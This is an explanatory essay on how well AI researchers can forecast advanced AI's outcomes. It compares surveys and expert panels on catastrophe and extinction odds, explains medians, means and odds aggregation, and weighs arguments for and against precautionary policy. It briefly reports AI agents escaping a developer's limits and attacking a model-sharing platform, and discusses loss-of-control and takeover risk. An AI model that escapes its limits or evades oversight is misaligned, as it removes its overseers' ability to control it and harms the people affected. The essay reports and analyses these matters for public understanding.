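# Whether AI researchers can forecast the outcomes of advanced AI, and what their uncertainty implies for policy

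## What is being forecast, and why the answer matters for policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as writing software, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Several companies aim to build systems that match or beat people at nearly all such work. Some researchers expect these systems to bring a large and lasting gain for humanity, and some think they could escape human control and cause human extinction. Many give weight to both possibilities, and some of the most prominent add that nobody really knows what will happen. Governments and developers must still decide whether to audit the most capable systems, slow their development, or leave the field alone.

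In the autumn of 2026 this disagreement became a public quarrel. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a "godfather" of AI, gives odds of 10% to 20% that the technology will destroy humanity within a few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Huang calling predictions of doom "hurtful".

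### Four questions about the future of AI

"Predicting AI" covers at least four questions: what AI systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, how that will affect economies and politics, and how it will turn out for humanity in the long run. Capability forecasts address the first two questions, and outcome forecasts address the last two, which range from wages in the next decade to the survival of the species.

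*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widely used products contain it, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. American manufacturers began to adopt electricity two to four decades before the gains showed up across the sector. The gap may be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and capable systems might speed up their own adoption.

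Confident predictions about AI's effects on work already contradict one another. Huang expects AI to transform every job and probably bring a four-day week, while Elon Musk expects that in less than 20 years most people won't have to work at all. Fortune reports these predictions alongside the views of Hinton, who also expects AI to replace many workers but says of the world ten years from now, "We have no idea what's going to happen."

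Someone can be right about a technology's capabilities and still be badly wrong about its long-run effects. Imagine a merchant in Mainz in 1455 who has seen Gutenberg's press and correctly predicts that books will become many times cheaper within a lifetime. The merchant then reasons that cheap Bibles will bind Christendom more closely together. Instead, the Reformation and the Wars of Religion followed, and later the scientific revolution, which the merchant had not thought of at all. The merchant understood the technology but misjudged what readers, priests and princes would do with printed books.

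Hinton and Huang both draw conclusions about extinction from how earlier predictions about AI turned out. Hinton points out that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea that rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". He was speaking after agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those events are good evidence about what AI systems can do and sometimes will do, but weaker evidence about extinction. Huang's inference has the same weakness, since he concludes from a supposedly bad forecasting record that the extinction figure deserves no attention.

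### Reading a forecast

Hinton's 10% to 20% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It was not calculated from past cases, the way an insurer estimates risk by counting crashes among similar drivers. Forecasters can still check a person's credences if enough of them concern events whose outcomes are later known. They call the person calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. They can't check a forecast of human extinction this way, because there is no series of past cases and nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it came true.

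A survey of people's probability estimates can produce different headline figures depending on how the answers are summarized. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 13.2%, and most of that comes from the one researcher who answered 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that found a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can choose the higher one to alarm readers or the lower one to reassure them.

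Those answers were also conditional forecasts. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe on that assumption, and a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, puts the overall chance of catastrophe by that route at 5%. Treating the 10% as the overall forecast would double that estimate.

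Forecasts are more useful to a government when they are conditional on what the government does. A bare "10% chance of doom" doesn't specify what the world is assumed to do about the risk. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how the path of AI would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices.

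### Who counts as an expert

"Leading AI researchers" can mean three different groups. The largest is academic authors, such as the 2,778 people who answered the 2023 survey. All of them had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six top venues, so a student with a single good paper could qualify. A much smaller group is the senior scientists and leaders of the companies that build the most capable systems. They see models before anyone else does, and some of them expect human-level AI within one to four years. They also have money at stake. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports an interview in which Hinton said that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling the public that it will neither go rogue nor cause mass unemployment.

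The prize winners, whom journalists quote most, disagree about the danger of AI, so a research prize evidently does not settle the matter. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the same line of work on neural networks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with LeCun, a friend whose views on some of these issues are very different from his own.

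Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. An engineer who tries a new training method often learns within days whether it worked, but gets no such feedback on a forecast about the end of the century. Outcomes that far ahead also depend on elections, wars, markets and laws as well as on algorithms.

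Superforecasters are people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting for 20 years and found methods that improve it, such as combining varied information and guarding against known biases. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust anyone. But they doubt that the skill carries over to existential risk from AI, because training doesn't help when there is little evidence to work from. They also suspect a bias among AI researchers, since people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to enter the field, and that belief makes it easier to think AI could change the world for the worse. There may therefore be no experts on the long-run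 outcomes of AI in the way there are experts on earthquakes or elections.

### Two arguments from the same doubt

Many people draw a practical conclusion from this. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The people who know most about AI cannot reliably forecast how it will turn out.
2. They say so themselves.
3. Some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic and irreversible.
4. Therefore policy toward AI should be more cautious than it is.

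The admission in step 2 is easy to document. "Nobody knows what's going to happen," Hinton told an audience in August 2026, and Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports his reply to Huang that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that "we still don't know how to make sure powerful AIs will not harm people". Unlike Hinton's statements, which are about predicting the future, Bengio's describes an unsolved engineering problem that would be a reason for care even if every forecast were excellent.

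Bengio (2024) concludes that, given the uncertainty, scientific decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle". This principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before there is proof of it.

The opposite argument starts from the same two steps:

1. The people who know most about AI cannot reliably forecast how it will turn out.
2. They say so themselves.
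3. A government should not restrict people because of harms that nobody can show to be likely.
4. Therefore fear of an AI catastrophe does not justify restricting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this version. They believe a state that limits freedom owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't meet that standard. They have in mind measures such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose real losses on identifiable people for a speculative benefit.

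The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that no one foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do and no one can foresee what AI will do, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", meaning that we should consider every specific scenario unlikely. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

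Neither argument succeeds as it stands. The cautious one first needs a reason to take the catastrophe seriously. Nobody can reliably forecast an alien invasion either, and governments do not prepare for one. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) supplies part of the missing step with the principle summarized in its title, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. The risk must still meet that lower bar. Expert credences are the obvious evidence that it does, but the argument starts by assuming they are unreliable. A defender would do better to point to a plausible way for things to go wrong, and to systems that are already escaping their controls.

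The argument for caution also holds only if caution would work and its downsides would be tolerable. Hinton's bus analogy makes this look easier than it is, because the would-be passenger knows the odds, can stay at the stop, and loses little by staying. Cowen considers a similar analogy, an airplane that may not land safely, and denies that anyone can stay on the ground. He argues that the calm decades Americans grew up in are ending anyway, that China would continue if the United States paused, and that a society that holds back gives up immense benefits, including help against other existential threats. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

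The claim that restriction will probably backfire is also an outcome forecast, which is a problem for their side. A reader who commented on their essay reasonably asked how they could be confident about what restrictions would do if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. To avoid relying on that forecast, the permissive argument has to place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so that there are none if the arguments are evenly balanced. Some people find this rule obvious, while others find it strange for a danger that we might get only one chance to handle.

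The blogger Scott Alexander replies more sharply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as saying "we have no idea what will happen" and concluding that it will be fine. He considers three arguments for that inference. The first is that inventions rarely kill everyone, so the starting estimate should be near zero. Alexander answers that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and start near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred scenarios and so has a 1% chance. He replies that the scenarios need not be equally likely, and that anyone can shrink the figure by inventing more of them. The third is that a danger should be counted as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who reasoned this way about whether the new coronavirus could spread between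 people.

The reply rebuts the claim that extinction is too remote to matter. It does not address Cowen's other premises, which are that standing still is impossible, that rivals will not wait, and that the benefits are large. Someone could accept all three and still think the danger is considerable. These premises are also forecasts, mostly about politics, and Cowen has just said that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term results of radical technologies.

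The permissive side also needs enough warning to change course later. The columnist Ross Douthat observes that societies usually restrain a technology once they know what they are afraid of, and that the nuclear test bans came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That precedent gives the permissive side some support, but it involved a disaster the world could survive. Hinton says of AI, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." If he is right, restrictions that wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima could come too late.

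There is little disagreement over the milder policies that "more cautious" can describe. Huang scorns the forecasts, but he thinks that laboratories unable to control their models should not ship them, and he supports auditors, as Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'*. Cowen has funded research on making AI systems do what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, though their commenter asked whether those policies would also help if the risk were high. The main disagreement is over measures that would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small, above all slowing or stopping development. Agreeing on the odds would not resolve it, because two officials with the same forecast can still differ over how much benefit they would give up to avoid a given harm.

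## How confident AI researchers say they are

The longest-running survey of what AI researchers expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents answered in December 2024, a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the results predate the events behind the current dispute.

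### Researchers who publish

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from six leading venues for AI research to take its survey. For the 2024 round, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About 10% of the recipients answered (2,052 people), and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Each of them got one of three versions of a question about the worst outcomes. Those who got the plainest version gave the probability that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

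The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% fourteen months later, but the mean hardly changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, puts the 2023 mean at 16.2%. (The 2023 mean of 9% mentioned earlier is for a different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes once high-level machine intelligence exists.) The median can jump because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents had given 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly to 5%. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried during 2024, but by less than the two medians suggest.

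The answers also lie far apart. About a quarter of the respondents (26%) gave 25% or more, while nearly half gave less than 10%.

The question also covers outcomes other than extinction. Someone who expects people to live on under the permanent control of machines could give a high probability while seeing almost no chance of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction, and that some evidence suggests a small share. A newspaper that reports a "10% chance of extinction" therefore claims more than the respondents did.

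Nine in ten people did not answer, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace's evidence against this comes mostly from the 2023 round, when 15% answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

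That is good evidence that activists did not produce the headline number. But people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave nearly the same answer as people who had thought about it a great deal, which is a bit unsettling. Self-selection can skew answers more than this. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before the talks began, and their mean was 50.5%.

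The AI Impacts sample probably also includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. She thinks they are still worth collecting because they show that some people who work in AI do worry about an existential catastrophe. People used to say that none did, which would have been a reason for the public to relax. Readers can accept this finding without believing that 10%, or any other number, is right.

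The earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, yet the median probability of something like extinction was 5% or 10% in every round and for every version of the question. The researchers' expected dates changed much more. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, but that date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The median risk did not change as the date moved closer between 2016 and 2023, perhaps because the researchers thought extra time to prepare would make little difference, or because they never connected the two answers.

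Few respondents to a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were purely optimistic or purely pessimistic. Many of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

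These odds do not imply a particular policy. According to Portfolio, when AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about AI safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

### A panel that answers every month

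A survey like ESPAI reaches different people each time, so a shift in the average may only reflect a change in who replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, puts new questions to the same people every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that hardly anyone had mapped the full range of expert views, despite all the public discussion of AI. The views of the heads of the leading laboratories are a poor guide to that range, since the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than they do.

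The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave of questions, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists rated how much AI will have mattered by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels.

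On average, the experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, which is on the scale of the arrival of our species. The remaining 30% is on level 7 or lower, so as a group they consider AI nearly as likely to rank with credit cards or below as with electricity. The superforecasters' averages for levels 8 to 10 are almost the same (34%, 23% and 8.5%). We can't tell from these averages alone whether individual forecasters are unsure or are each sure of something different.

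The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, so it could track how 264 individual experts and superforecasters changed their answers. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 74% changed their forecast by one level or less, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The number of lowered forecasts is surprising given how fast AI was progressing, and it suggests that people's views about 2040 depend on more than the release of new models.

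Silver's scale measures how large an effect is, not whether it is good or bad, so a level-10 outcome could be the end of disease or human extinction. When asked about direction, 57.5% of experts expected AI to do the United States more good than harm over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths. The panelists gave the probability that AI would directly cause such an event under two assumptions about where AI stands in 2030. In the slow scenario it is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

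| State of AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the chance under one scenario, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. An expert who agreed with both rows, and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the overall chance by 2100 at 6%. If the expert instead gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, the overall figure would be 4%.

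The 10% in the last cell matches ESPAI's 10% only by coincidence. The LEAP figure assumes rapid progress, stops at 2100, and counts disasters that most of humanity would survive. The ESPAI figure assumes no particular pace of progress, has no end date in its simplest version, and includes a loss of human power that might kill nobody.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause this century, and the typical expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If AI progresses slowly, AI's share is about 30%. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves laws and institutions less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever grow so large. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

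The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%. Experts thought such an event more likely than the public did, even though they were more hopeful about AI's overall effect.

The panel also forecast large benefits. In June and July 2026 the organizers asked about benefits under the same two scenarios, and published the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expects average US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, compared with 79 now. The forecasts for yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 1.65 million with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The median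 expert also sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the rapid scenario, so the panel's answers include reasons both to slow down and to speed up.

### Specialists in AI risk

A third group of experts gave higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasoning before they revise. In late 2025, the researchers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts came from 37 countries (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*).

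The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are. Among the most severe risks, the highest estimate that Saeri and colleagues report was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The estimate for racing between developers was 16.6%. When the experts assumed instead that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions, their average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

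These odds are high for a five-year period, but "catastrophic" is defined broadly here. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm over the others.

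NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* summarized the results as a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm, which is too low even by the panel's own numbers. The chance that at least one of the 24 harms happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5%. If 18 of them were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. They are far from independent (an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon would fall under at least two headings), so the implied figure is somewhere between 21.5% and 85%, but the study doesn't give an exact one.

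The LEAP experts seem much less worried. They gave a 25% chance that a major harm event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that one happens by 2050. Multiplying that by the 62% chance they gave of such an event by 2050 makes about 15%, even though the event needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage to count. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk, with a much higher death threshold and a slightly shorter period. Part of the gap may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counts, and from its use of means, which a few very worried people can pull upward. The rest probably reflects who took part. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers at large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes and AI policymakers. Many of them deal with AI's dangers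 for a living, so they may know more about those dangers than other people but may also overrate them.

On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative writes that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious in the project's paper. They describe 10% as a convenient reference line, say that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it, and warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

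### What researchers worry about most

A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers it had found through preprints from 2020 to early 2024, and the paper presents the answers of 4,260 of them. The team did not ask for probabilities. In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. When asked to compare AI's benefits and risks, 87% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% said the risks are greater. In an earlier survey of the British public, those figures were 57% and 28%.

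O'Donovan and colleagues think these results correct a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. They also criticize ESPAI, arguing that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and that its demand for probabilities hides how unsure and varied those researchers are. Grace replies, correctly, that her sampling is better. The University College London team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4% of those invited, and they weren't paid to take part. However, a blank text box doesn't prompt people to think about extinction, as a question about it does.

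Both sets of results can be true, because the two teams asked about different things. Each researcher in the London survey could name only one chief worry, and someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster could easily worry more about disinformation that is already widespread. The 3% also looks less negligible beside the most common answer, malicious use, which got only 10.6%. Misuse got 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% and jobs 7.1%. Another 4% named alignment and control, or whether AI will do what people want, which is closely related to the existential worry.

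ESPAI's data show the same pattern. When asked in 2024 about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% had that level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. The respondents' median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

The 87% is harder to reconcile with that median. By most measures, only enormous benefits could outweigh a 10% chance of losing everything. Some researchers may believe the benefits are that large. More of them were probably giving a general impression of a technology they like and work on, without calculating expected harms and benefits. If so, the 87% is weak evidence that researchers have weighed the danger and found it acceptable. The 10% is likewise weak evidence that they are deeply afraid, since people who took such odds seriously would presumably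 mention them more often when asked about their worries.

Both surveys date from 2024. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it shouldn't be grouped with the 10% estimates. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. The sample is too small to show whether opinion has shifted since 2024, but the results suggest that optimism and alarm still coexist among researchers.

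### Researchers who give their own odds

Surveys of authors miss much of what people inside the leading companies think. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) fills a little of this gap with interviews of 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

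A year later some company researchers began giving their odds in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), supported his claim and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10%. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

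Hubinger qualified his estimate, but most headlines left the qualifications out. He said that it was a personal view and that the risk from current models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. He worries about later systems. He wrote that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one.

Other researchers soon gave their own views. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human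 extinction warning*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI was more open about his uncertainty. In Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, he describes the laboratories as racing blindfolded and says it is guesswork whether the race ends with a cure for cancer, the loss of all jobs or everyone's death.

The heads of AI companies have recently been vaguer about the risks, and their best-known estimates are old. The advocacy paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of these estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but without giving a figure. In September 2026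 both talked about the pace of AI development instead. Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for slower development and independent evaluation of models, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

It is hard to know how far to trust executives on this. Coxon says that they try to sound sensible in the press and admit to fear in private. A cynic could suspect instead that they exaggerate AI's power in public because it helps sell their products. Hubinger and Nanda are a little easier to believe because their remarks embarrassed their employers, though people who take jobs in AI safety are more likely than others to think AI is dangerous.

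Some people expect AI to cause human extinction. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the death of everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome". Yann LeCun has for years dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Scripps News also spoke to two other skeptics. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a second doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could simply design a plague, because making a virus requires exactly the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and most attempts would fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the predictions themselves, arguing that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

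Xing's argument is a reason to think one route to disaster is less likely, but it doesn't bear on the others. Khlaaf's argument counts against confident optimism as much as confident doom, because nobody can test a 0% estimate of the risk either.

Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In March 2026, he told Canada's House of Commons that it is unacceptable to deploy models that could escape human control, and that such models are "on the horizon". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes this along with Hinton's remark to the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". Hinton also said in that interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

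By then, Hubinger, Nanda, Hinton and the median ESPAI respondent had all used the figure of 10%. This is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. Hubinger and Nanda gave 10% as a minimum. Hinton was judging a figure already in the news, and he had earlier given 10% to 20% over a few decades, so either he now expected the danger sooner or he was politely accepting someone else's estimate. The ESPAI respondents were answering a broader question in 2024. Many people would also use 10% to mean that something is unlikely but far too likely to ignore, and if that is all Hinton meant, his two remarks are reasonably consistent.

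## Personal doubt, disagreement and the wording of questions

An average estimate of 10% can describe very different groups of researchers. Every researcher might give a 10% chance of catastrophe, or one in ten might be certain of catastrophe while the rest are certain it won't happen. A government learns little by consulting more researchers if they all share the same doubt, but if they are certain of opposite outcomes, some of them are right, and it would be useful to find out who.

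### Measuring doubt and disagreement

The organizers of LEAP have estimated how much of each there is among their experts. On questions about quantities, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each panelist gives three figures. The central one is as likely to be too high as too low. The low and high ones each leave a 25% chance that the truth lies beyond them. The organizers fit a curve to each person's three figures and mix the curves into one pooled distribution. A standard result called the law of total variance then splits the spread of that distribution into two parts:

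total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average personal variance is then 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from personal doubt and half from disagreement.

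The real panel gives almost the same result. Across all such questions in the first three waves, in 2025, individual experts' own doubt made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts made up 51%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For work hours in 2030, the split was 53% doubt and 47% disagreement. The fitted curves involve some guesswork about extreme outcomes, but a cruder comparison also shows that experts differ from one another about as much as each doubts their own forecast. The typical expert's own low and high figures were 9% and 28%, and the middle half of the experts' central figures ran from 9% to 30%.

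The panelists' written comments show both personal doubt and disagreement. One panelist described "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives", one that AI is overhyped and the other that humans are deluded about being special. Another called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

The half-and-half split shouldn't be applied to extinction, because it comes from questions about quantities, for which panelists can give a range. For an event that either happens or doesn't, they give a single percentage, and an answer of 10% doesn't show whether a panelist has thought about the question for years or hardly thought about it.

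### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 19.4%. A less familiar summary is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability gives about 8.2%.

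The three summaries react very differently if one of the researchers who said 1% says 0.01% instead:

| Summary | Original answers | One 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.2% | 3.4% |

Taking the mean assumes that each researcher is equally likely to have the right view. Changing an answer from 1% to 0.01% hardly affects the mean, though the two differ by a factor of a hundred. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so the 60% answer could become 99% without changing it. This helps if the extreme answers are careless, but it loses important information if they come from the people who know most.

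Very small probabilities sharply lower a geometric mean, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds the geometric mean appealing in theory but could not apply it directly to ESPAI's forecasts of dates because too many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

None of these numbers is what the field believes. In the example, only one researcher out of five holds the median view, and nobody holds either of the others. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, in that order. These add up to 75%, so the "median researcher" of the headlines can't be a real respondent. The means do add up to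 100%, but the mean for an extremely good outcome is 23%, while the median is 10%.

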